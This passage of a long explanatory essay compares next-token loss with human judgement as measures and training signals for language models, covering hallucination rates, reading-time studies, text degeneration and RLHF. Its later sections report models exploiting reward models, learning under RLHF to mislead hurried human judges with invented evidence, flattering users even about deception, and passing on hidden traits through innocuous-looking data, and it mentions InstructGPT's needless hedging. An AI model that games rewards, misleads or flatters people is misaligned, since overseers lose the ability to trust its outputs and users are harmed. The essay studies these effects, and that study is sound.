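| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every penalised score. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state the penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses three, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. At 60 per cent, it would gain 0.6 points and lose 1.2 on average. When the researchers stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. Telling a model the penalty for mistakes is therefore not enough to make it judge its own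 knowledge well.

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, doubt that better tests could eliminate hallucinations. They argue that a transformer continues patterns in text and has no representation of the limits of its knowledge, so it has no basis for abstaining. In their view, only an external system that checks claims can do that. They built one that blocks any answer a structured database doesn't support, and report that it prevented every false answer in their experiments.

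But a model can also learn when to produce the tokens "I don't know". *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to answer "NA". GPT-5 nano made up an answer 0.5 per cent of the time, while Llama 3.2 3B did so 92 per cent of the time. Some models can evidently recognise many unfamiliar names without an outside checker. Real but obscure species would probably be harder, because a model might have picked up a little about them. An outside checker, too, can confirm only what its database contains.

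### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses to measure guessing. The company defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of questions it answered wrongly divided by the number it either answered wrongly or declined to answer. When the company launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

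The rates now vary widely. Artificial Analysis reported 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026).

Suppose two models have the same accuracy, each answering 60 questions out of 100 correctly. A model with a rate of 59 per cent would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong and decline 16, so 28 per cent of the answers a user received would be false. A model with a rate of 4 per cent would get about two wrong, so only 3 per cent of its answers would be false.

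But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. In one earlier set of Artificial Analysis results, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 per cent. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Comparisons with 2025 also need care, because in October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' overall scores.

All these models have had post-training, so the figures can't isolate the effect of next-token loss. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss than GPT-4 on OpenAI's code, yet it still guesses on most of the questions it can't answer. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a finished product will be honest about what it doesn't know. But post-training may have taught Astra to guess and Argon to decline. The rate of guessing can also change quickly between versions. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview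 tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the Gemini model's rate was 38 percentage points lower than its predecessor's.

### What to expect from the loss alone

A model trained only on next-token loss should make few mistakes in spelling, grammar, or facts that its training text repeats often and consistently, such as the capitals of countries. When sources disagree, it will reproduce each of their claims some of the time, in proportions that depend on the kind of document the prompt resembles. When a fact appears rarely or never in the training text, the model will usually write a plausible guess in the confident style people use for things they know.

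A user can still detect some of these guesses by asking the model the same question twice. If the model has no information about when someone was born and spreads its probability evenly over the year, the two answers will agree only about once in 365 attempts. Discarding every pair that disagrees would remove almost all of the invented birthdays.

The same method would make the Great Wall myth more common. Two answers would agree on the myth 49 per cent of the time and on the truth 9 per cent, so 84 per cent of the agreeing pairs would state the myth, up from 70 per cent of single answers. Asking more times would raise that share further, because the model's probabilities accurately reflect what people wrote. To get the truth more often, someone has to choose better training text, write a prompt that resembles a reliable source, or train the model further on which answers are true.

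## Do probability and human judgement rank text alike?

A popular myth can be more probable than the truth, so probability doesn't rank statements by how true they are. It might still rank sentences as people do when they judge grammar, ease of reading or writing quality, and researchers have compared the two rankings on all three. The rankings match best for pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and worst when a model scores text it generated.

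### Grammatical but improbable

In 1957, the linguist Noam Chomsky made up the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It makes no sense and was extremely improbable at the time, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical. They reject the same words in reverse order. Chomsky argued that ranking word sequences by their statistical resemblance to English would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list.

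Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, agree with him and offer an explanation. They assume that a writer chooses a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with a mistake. Roughly,

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(mistake)

A sentence with a mistake can therefore be more probable than a correct one if its message is common enough. Suppose people write that "he" went to the store 1,000 times as often as they write that Cordelia did, and that using the wrong pronoun makes a sentence 200 times less probable. The incorrect "He went to the store herself" is then five times as probable as the correct "Cordelia went to the store herself". Hu and colleagues found a real case in the small model GPT-2. People mostly write about one moon, and the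 model gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge".

GPT-2's ranking may be correct as a prediction of frequency. A person who had to bet on which of those sentences appears more often might well choose the ungrammatical one too.

### What a minimal pair removes

Researchers test what a model has learned about grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a single feature, such as "The moon emerges" and "The moon emerge". Both express the same message, so its probability cancels when we subtract one sentence's log probability from the other's, leaving only the effect of the mistake. Length and word frequency mostly cancel as well. Every extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below one, and a rare word lowers it whether or not the grammar is right, but these factors affect both sentences about equally when they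 have the same length and nearly the same words.

Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80 per cent of the time. Where people had rated each sentence separately on a seven-point scale, pairs with a bigger gap in ratings tended to have a bigger gap in log probability. In English, this agreement weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning, as the account predicts. The Chinese data showed no clear sign of this weakening.

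Hu and colleagues then pooled the English sentences and looked for a score that would separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones without pairing them. Lau, Clark and Lappin had investigated such scores in 2017, on the idea that grammaticality isn't simply a ranking by probability but depends on it in a more complicated way. One score subtracts the log of each word's overall frequency from its log probability in context, then averages over the sentence, so that sentences aren't marked down for containing rare words. Hu and colleagues tried this score and four others. With the best one, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That is not far below the result for matched pairs, but the two best scores needed a correction for length.

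Leivada and colleagues, whom the paper cites as critics, object that people can judge a sentence by itself, and argue that a model that needs a comparison differs from people in an important way. However, the same models almost always write grammatical sentences, which is consistent with the poor separation. If a billion grammatical sentences shared 99 per cent of a model's probability, each would have less than a one-in-a-billion probability on average, and a single common mistake could easily be more probable than that. So even a model that had learned every rule might have no probability cut-off that separates grammatical sentences from the rest.

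Asking the model directly whether a sentence is grammatical has a different problem, because a model could have learned English grammar perfectly and still be unable to answer if it had never seen the word "grammatical".

### Why better predictors fit readers worse

People also react to text without deliberately judging it. They read predictable words faster. Psychologists measure a word's predictability by its surprisal, the negative log of its probability given the words before it. This equals the next-token loss summed over the word's tokens. Early studies found that models with a lower loss predicted reading times better. From about 2022, studies using larger models began to find that models with a lower loss predicted reading times worse.

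Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used reading times from 181 people who read stories at their own pace and eye-tracking data from 10 people who read newspaper editorials. They first predicted the times from simple features such as word length, then added each model's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved. In all three families, surprisal from the smallest model improved the predictions most, and the improvement shrank as models got larger and their perplexity fell.

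The larger models mispredicted reading times mainly for names, other nouns and adjectives. They assign "Presley" such a high probability after "Elvis" that its surprisal implies a reader will hardly pause. But earlier research found that people take longer over famous names than over ordinary nouns, because the names bring associations to mind. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from things readers do besides predicting.

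The amount of training also matters. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) found that most models of current design fit reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and fit them less well with further training. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) found that the effect remained in models trained on text without the test passages, which rules out exposure to those passages as the cause. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) reports a similar pattern in brain scans.

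Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, blame the models' memory. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. A model is therefore much more likely than a reader to have learned that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. It can also recall exact words from thousands of words earlier, and may be able to track several readings of a sentence at once. People have great difficulty with "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb, but models' probabilities imply only mild difficulty.

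In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) suggest a different explanation, that reading times mostly reflect simpler statistics, such as how often one word follows another. Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, but the brain response associated with recognising it comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. They therefore have to start planning their next eye movement before they have fully worked out how the latest words fit together. Michaelov and Levy compared ten models, at different points in training, with reading times from 470 people. The fit was generally best when the models' probabilities most resembled counts of short word sequences, and it declined as the models learned more complex patterns. This is only a correlation, but it could explain why more training makes the fit worse.

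Neither explanation covers every text. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained five models on the same Chinese text and tested them on three sets of reading times. The table shows, for three of the models, how much surprisal improved predictions of total reading time. The figures depend on the amount of data, so they can be compared only within a row.

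| What people read | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,506 | 2,642 |
| News reports | 365 | 508 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 100 | 28 |

The largest model did best on the novel and clearly worst on the encyclopedia passages. Factual knowledge may be more useful for predicting an encyclopedia than a novel, which would fit Oh and Linzen's account, but three sets of texts are too few to tell.

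All this gives a psychologist who wants a model of a reader a reason to choose a small model, but it isn't evidence of a fault in the loss. The loss measures how well a model predicts the text, and a model that knows where Elvis was born predicts it better than a reader who doesn't.

### People at the models' own task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* describes two games that measured people's predictions more directly than reading times do. In one, 60 players went through passages of web text, guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29 per cent correct, compared with 56 per cent for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26 and 32 per cent.

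Players had to guess tokens, which are often fragments of words. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. This may be because fragments are awkward for people to guess, or because the remaining words included fewer of the rare names that models predict better than people do.

The other game estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 players compared two tokens at a time, one from the real text and one suggested by GPT-2. They said how likely each was to be the real one. Such comparisons are enough to calculate a probability. If a player thinks "couch" is half as likely as "sofa", "bench" is a tenth as likely, and nothing else is possible, then "sofa" has a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.1), or 0.625. People again did worse than fairly small models. But the estimate assumes that all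 players would give the same probabilities and that they responded in the best possible way to a complicated scoring rule. The paper calls the second assumption questionable.

A more basic objection is that the games measured deliberate guesses rather than the predictions a brain makes while reading. The players had to turn a feeling about the text into an explicit answer, which most had never practised, while the models had trained on exactly this task. If the brain learns language partly by prediction, its internal predictions may be much better than the guesses players can report. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models may have outscored the players because they store more general knowledge.

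The reading-time studies partly answer the objection about deliberate guesses, because people pause over words without having to learn a game. These studies also suggest that names and rare nouns are more predictable to large models than to readers. But if Michaelov and Levy are right, reading times reflect only the quick, shallow part of human prediction, and how well the rest of the brain predicts is still unknown.

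The games show that loss is a poor way to compare people with models. The players could presumably follow an argument or spot a contradiction far better than the 125-million-parameter model that beat them. The evidence linking loss to ability comes from comparing models with one another, and there is no reason to expect the link to hold for a reader who learned differently.

### When a model scores its own text

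So far, every score has been for text that people wrote or researchers chose. Developers sometimes measure the perplexity of a model's own output as well, and treat a low value as a sign of fluent writing. This changes what the number means. On human text, the expected loss is −Σ p ln q, where p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's. On text sampled from the model, it becomes

expected loss = −Σ q ln q

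The formula no longer includes the true probabilities, so a model that always wrote the same sentence, with complete certainty, would get a perfect score of zero.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that choosing the most probable text can give very poor results. A version of GPT-2 continued the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, using several methods of choosing tokens. Beam search keeps several possible continuations at each step and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Nucleus sampling, which the paper introduced, picks each token at random from the most probable ones, taking just enough of them to make up a set share of the total probability, here 95 per cent. The last column gives the share of passages that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

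| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random choice from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The two methods that searched for probable text produced text with by far the lowest perplexity and the most loops. Given a news story about unicorns, beam search wrote the name of a Mexican university over and over. Each time a phrase repeats, the model gives the next repetition a higher probability, so the loop continues.

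Holtzman and colleagues suspect that human text is never the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. Random variation in word choice is another reason. Suppose writers choose "sofa" 70 per cent of the time and "couch" 30 per cent, independently, at 100 places in a text. A perfect model would give its lowest loss, 0.36 nats at each place, to the version with "sofa" in all 100, which almost nobody would write. A typical human version would have "couch" in about 30 places and an average loss of 0.61 nats. Holtzman and colleagues therefore recommend aiming for the perplexity of human text rather than the lowest possible.

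Random choice from all tokens fails in the opposite way. The model gives a tiny probability to each of tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. If these add up to 1 per cent at every step, and the other 99 per cent is distributed perfectly, the loss on human text rises by only about 0.01 nats per token. But when the model writes 200 tokens, it will choose at least one unsuitable token 87 per cent of the time, and everything after that has to continue from the mistake. This is a weakness of the loss as a measure, because a difference too small to notice on human text can spoil most of what a model writes.

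Finlayson and colleagues (2023) later proved, in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, that discarding all tokens below some probability can guarantee that the model picks only tokens that could really occur in that context. The theory explains why this method works, but the method can also discard good tokens that are rare.

These experiments used a model from 2019, but repetitive text from newer models can also have misleadingly low perplexity. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways to make newer models write about a chosen subject. Methods that changed a model's internal activations often made the text repetitive when they succeeded. The researchers measured perplexity with a separate model from the one that wrote the text, and it could be low for repetitive text and high for fluent text in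 a complex style. The number of different words divided by the total number of words tracked fluency more closely.

An AI judge scored fluency in that study from 0 to 2. It gave the same score as a human rater for about 85 per cent of the samples the raters checked, though the raters were the paper's own authors.

A second model can't be relied on to detect when a text generator is stuck in a loop, because any competent model will predict the repetition. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) encountered this problem in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, using 128 versions of one model, each trained on a different selection of private text. They estimate how much private information the output reveals from how much the versions' predictions differ. Repetitive text makes those predictions similar, so a broken text generator looks safer than it is.

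### What human raters miss

People sometimes prefer more probable text, even though very probable text fails. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) found that readers rated short texts more highly when the model favoured probable words, but that these ratings did not reveal a serious defect.

A person who reads a model's sentences one at a time can tell whether each one is good, but not what the model fails to write, so a program that copied a single excellent sentence from its training text would pass every time. Perplexity on human text, by contrast, heavily penalises a model that can't produce some of the things people write, but hardly penalises one that occasionally writes nonsense.

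Hashimoto and colleagues combined probability and human judgement in a measure called HUSE, short for Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation. They collected 100 texts by people and 100 by a model. For each text, they recorded the model's log probability divided by the text's length, and the average of 20 people's ratings of how typical the text seemed. A simple program then classifies each text as written by a person or by the model, using the 16 texts with the most similar pairs of numbers. HUSE is twice the program's error rate, so it is 1 if the program does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right.

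Two numbers are enough because the best possible guess about who wrote a text depends only on whether people or the model would be more likely to produce it. The model's probability is available directly. The human probability is unknown, but people's ratings are a reasonable substitute, since on Reddit comments they had a correlation of 0.92 with how often a sentence occurred.

The researchers varied a setting called temperature. At 1.0, the model samples tokens with its ordinary probabilities. At 0.7, the likelier tokens become more probable, so "sofa" would go from 70 to 77 per cent. The table shows how often the program misclassified a text. An error rate of 50 per cent means it couldn't distinguish the model's texts from people's.

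| Task | Temperature | Errors using ratings only | Errors using ratings and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1.0 | 29% | 26.5% |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 46% | 13% |
| Replies to comments | 1.0 | 28% | 28% |
| Replies to comments | 0.7 | 46% | 24.5% |

Lowering the temperature made the model's headlines almost indistinguishable from real ones when they were judged by human ratings alone. But they became easier to detect than before when the model's probabilities were also taken into account, because the model had stopped producing many of the headlines people write. For example, when the American football team the Buffalo Bills sacked their president, a journalist wrote that the team had shaken up the "front office". The model gave this unusual phrase an extremely low probability. Its own headline was plainer and clumsier, but got the same human rating as the journalist's,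 4.3.

Here the human judges miss something that the loss captures. This matters more to someone who wants a thousand different stories than to someone who needs one good headline. A low HUSE score proves that a model's text differs from people's, but a high score can't prove that the two match, because the ratings may miss differences that a better judge would notice.

Hashimoto and colleagues also criticise the common practice of measuring perplexity with the model's full probabilities but showing people text from beam search. This makes the model's text appear both varied and good, although neither sampling from the full probabilities nor beam search produces text that is both.

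Holtzman and colleagues found the same difference when they applied HUSE to their own method, nucleus sampling. The method gives most tokens a probability of zero, and almost any long human text contains one of them, so its loss on human text is infinite. Its HUSE score was close to zero for the same reason, although people favoured its output. They had to mix in 10 per cent of the model's original probabilities to get a useful score. Nucleus sampling then scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for random choice from all tokens, which is the reverse of how the two methods rank by loss on human text.

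## Is human judgement a better training signal?

Developers can use people's ratings to train a model as well as to evaluate it. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), addresses several complaints about next-token loss. A person comparing two versions of the ward instruction can see that "five" means the same as "5" and that "50" is dangerous. People rate text the model wrote itself, and they rate the whole response, so one wrong digit can lead to a low rating. But a person can catch the error only if they know what a safe dose is and notice the digit.

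### From comparisons to a reward

RLHF starts with a pretrained model, usually one that developers have already trained on example responses. People read two of its responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each response a number, r. For responses A and B,

probability that people prefer A = 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

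With a lead of one point, people are predicted to prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and with two points, 88 per cent. The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice people made. This is the same formula as next-token loss, with choices in place of tokens.

The language model then writes new responses, and the training program adjusts it to increase the average of

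r − β × ln(p_new/p_old)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives its response, and p_old is the probability it gave before RLHF. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and β sets how heavily the program penalises it. Stiennon and colleagues use this penalty to discourage the model from always writing the same kind of response, and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained to score.

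The objective is highest when p_new is proportional to p_old × e^(r/β). Suppose the old model gives a vague answer 70 per cent of the time and a precise one 30 per cent of the time, and the precise answer scores one point higher. The best new model gives the precise answer 54 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 76 per cent of the time if β is 0.5. An answer the old model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. RLHF therefore adds to what the model learned in pretraining rather than replacing it, by making some of the possible responses more common.

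The amount of information in human comparisons supports the same conclusion. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of summaries, so the choices carry at most about 8 kilobytes of information, the size of roughly three pages of plain text. That is too little to teach a model English, but it may be enough to train a model that can already write English to produce the summaries people want.

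### Summaries and instructions

In a 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. In 61 per cent of comparisons, people preferred the summaries of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those the posts' authors had written. For a model ten times larger, trained only to predict the authors' summaries, the figure was 43 per cent. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their lead. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a version with 6.7 billion parameters to the authors' about 65 per cent of the time.

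The reward model also detected errors that involve few tokens. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time. Its faults included a bias towards length. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 63 per cent of the time, while human judges preferred it 76 per cent of the time.

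Log probability was a poor substitute for the reward model in predicting which summaries people preferred. When people compared two summaries by RLHF models, the one they preferred had the higher log probability under a model trained on the authors' summaries no more than half the time. The reward model gave the preferred summary the higher score 62 per cent of the time.

Collecting the judgements took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to have people spend the same time writing excellent summaries for a comparison model to predict. Some of the advantage may therefore come from careful human work rather than from training on judgements.

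In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to requests that OpenAI's customers were sending to its models. About 40 contractors wrote example responses and ranked four to nine of the model's responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. The contractors preferred the resulting InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good responses. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

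The comparison with GPT-3 exaggerates what the rankings contributed, because nobody had trained GPT-3 to answer requests. A fairer comparison is with a model of the same size trained to predict the contractors' example responses with ordinary next-token loss. The largest InstructGPT model still beat that model by a large margin, winning 73 per cent of the time.

The same project produced direct evidence against using the loss to decide when to stop training. The loss on held-out example responses began to rise after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes because both the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving.

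But RLHF also lowered the model's scores on some reading and translation tests. Strengthening the penalty did not fully restore them. Mixing in ordinary next-token training on pretraining text worked better and raised one score above GPT-3's, though some scores remained lower. The final objective therefore combined the reward, the penalty and the next-token loss.

A model trained this way also picks up its judges' habits. OpenAI had told the contractors to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and South-East Asia, and any two of them agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of new contractors almost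 as well as those of the contractors they were trained on, so they had learned more than individual quirks. But this is little evidence of how well they would predict the choices of people unlike the contractors.

### Past the peak

A reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained against it will tend to find them. In RLHF, the language model writes the text that is scored, so it can move towards text that the reward model overrates, much as a search for the most probable text leads to repetitive loops. It cannot do this in pretraining, where it is scored on text that somebody else wrote.

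In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect without paying for huge numbers of human ratings by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then trained language models to score well on the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while those from the gold model rose at first and then fell.

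They also tried a simpler method, best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score then followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the formula puts the gold score back where it started, with all the improvement gone. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results with n up to 1,000 and then checked it at 60,000. For reinforcement learning, b × ln d takes the place of b × d, so the decline is more gradual.

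The fall in quality must come from systematic errors in how the reward model scores the unusual responses that strong training produces. Random error alone would slow the gains in quality but not reverse them. Suppose the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and the two have equal variance. Half of any gain in reward would then be noise and half would be real, so quality should still rise, at half the rate of the reward.

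Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance. The penalty β made the language model move away from the original model more slowly, but at any given distance the gold score was the same as without the penalty, so stopping early would have done as well. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

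Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them too, with GPT-4 judging quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao's curve as the closest earlier measurement of the effect. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the effect with human judges. Light training improved their summaries, but under the strongest training people's preferences were the opposite of what the reward model predicted.

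Developers can collect new comparisons of the model's latest responses and retrain the reward model. This corrects errors in the reward model's predictions of what people prefer, but it doesn't help if people prefer the wrong responses.

### Judges who miss the mistake

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared one group's overall ratings of responses, on a scale of 1 to 5, with the specific errors another group marked in them. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it far less, so a single preference score can hide them.

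The researchers then told models to write either confidently or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The paid raters missed factual errors, especially in confident text. They thought the cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Across all the responses, the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality was 0.68. Better responses may also sound more assertive, so the correlation alone doesn't prove bias, but the comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of it.

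If raters reward confidence, RLHF should make models convincing faster than it makes them right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported this effect. The models either answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers, or wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. The table compares their judgements of the models' output before and after RLHF.

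| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong responses approved, before | Wrong responses approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct responses barely changed. After RLHF, the models invented more plausible evidence, and their programs were harder to read.

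These figures need a large correction. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward models never saw the stories. The language model saw only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which in more than 85 per cent of cases was too little to answer the question. Neither could learn which answers were true, so training could reward only persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model, with full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

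They did not repeat the human ratings or the other two experiments, but they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. Wen told them that the reward model's limited view was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study had not seen whole stories either. The story results are therefore best read as showing what happens when a judge can't check the answer. A patient reading medical advice can be in that position, but it isn't the normal condition of RLHF, and when the judge had proper information, the same kind of reward made the model more accurate. Wen and colleagues' own control supports this, since wrong answers from models trained on true correctness misled people far less often.

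### Flattery

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can encourage models to mislead people, and say this has happened in real products. They distinguish paid raters, who follow instructions, from users, who press a button when they are pleased.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The updated model had begun to praise poor ideas and endorse users' doubts and anger. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well on standard tests, and users in a trial had liked it. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results and released it. Human judgement therefore both caused the problem and detected it,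 depending on who was judging and what they were asked to look for.

Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found the same problem in eleven leading models. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also trusted the model more and rated its flattering responses as better, so a reward built from those ratings would have reinforced the harmful flattery.

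Next-token loss does not reward a model for pleasing the reader. A base model learns to predict flattery where people write flattery, and a harsh review where they write one. RLHF creates an incentive to flatter, and can also damage the model's calibration.

### Traits that readers can't see

People also judge training data when they choose what to train a model on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which data that passes this inspection can still change a model's behaviour.

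*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The lists contain no reference to cats. The researchers then train a second model, the student, to predict the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names cats, and may do so with the teacher's enthusiasm. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and found it in an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

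Training can pick up a pattern that readers miss. Suppose the teacher's fondness for cats raises the probability of one number from 1 per cent to 1.2 per cent. No reader would notice the difference, and learning it lowers the student's loss by only 0.0002 nats per token. Over 100,000 tokens, though, a student that has learned it gives the data a probability about 180 million times higher than one that hasn't. If the student started with the same parameters as the teacher, the parameter changes that reproduce the teacher's pattern of numbers may also reproduce its fondness for cats.

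The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones fixed. If the title is right, the danger depends on how developers fine-tune, and may be much smaller in pretraining, which changes all the parameters. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether the GPT-4o result has the same cause.

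Even if the effect is narrow, it limits what human approval of data can guarantee. A reader could approve every list of numbers and still not know what a student model would learn from them. Asking the student about animals would reveal the trait, but an evaluator would have to think of asking.

### Judgement during pretraining

RLHF begins after a model has already learned to predict falsehoods and insults. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used judgement from the start of training. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens and compared ordinary next-token loss with five alternatives. They used automatic scorers instead of people. One estimated how offensive each sentence was, another detected personal information, and a third checked whether Python code followed a style guide.

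The best method overall kept the next-token loss. The researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of code, according to its score, and trained the model to predict the marked text. After training, users started from the "good" marker. The model still learned from offensive sentences, but as examples of what follows the "bad" marker. Models learn that British spellings predict "sofa" in the same way, but here the researchers added the clue to the text.

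The average offensiveness score of the models' text fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Removing the low-scoring documents also worked well, but harmed the model's abilities more on two of the three tasks. Using human judgement throughout pretraining also worked better than adding it at the end. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 when the markers were used from the start, 0.0018 when they were used only in the second half of training, and 0.0023 when they were used only in the last tenth.

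The marked models did slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing programs. They also remained vulnerable to hostile prompts, which were still drawing worse text from them after ten rounds of refinement. Korbak and colleagues measured success with the same scorers they had used in training, so a model that had learned to exploit a scorer's errors would have looked better than it was.

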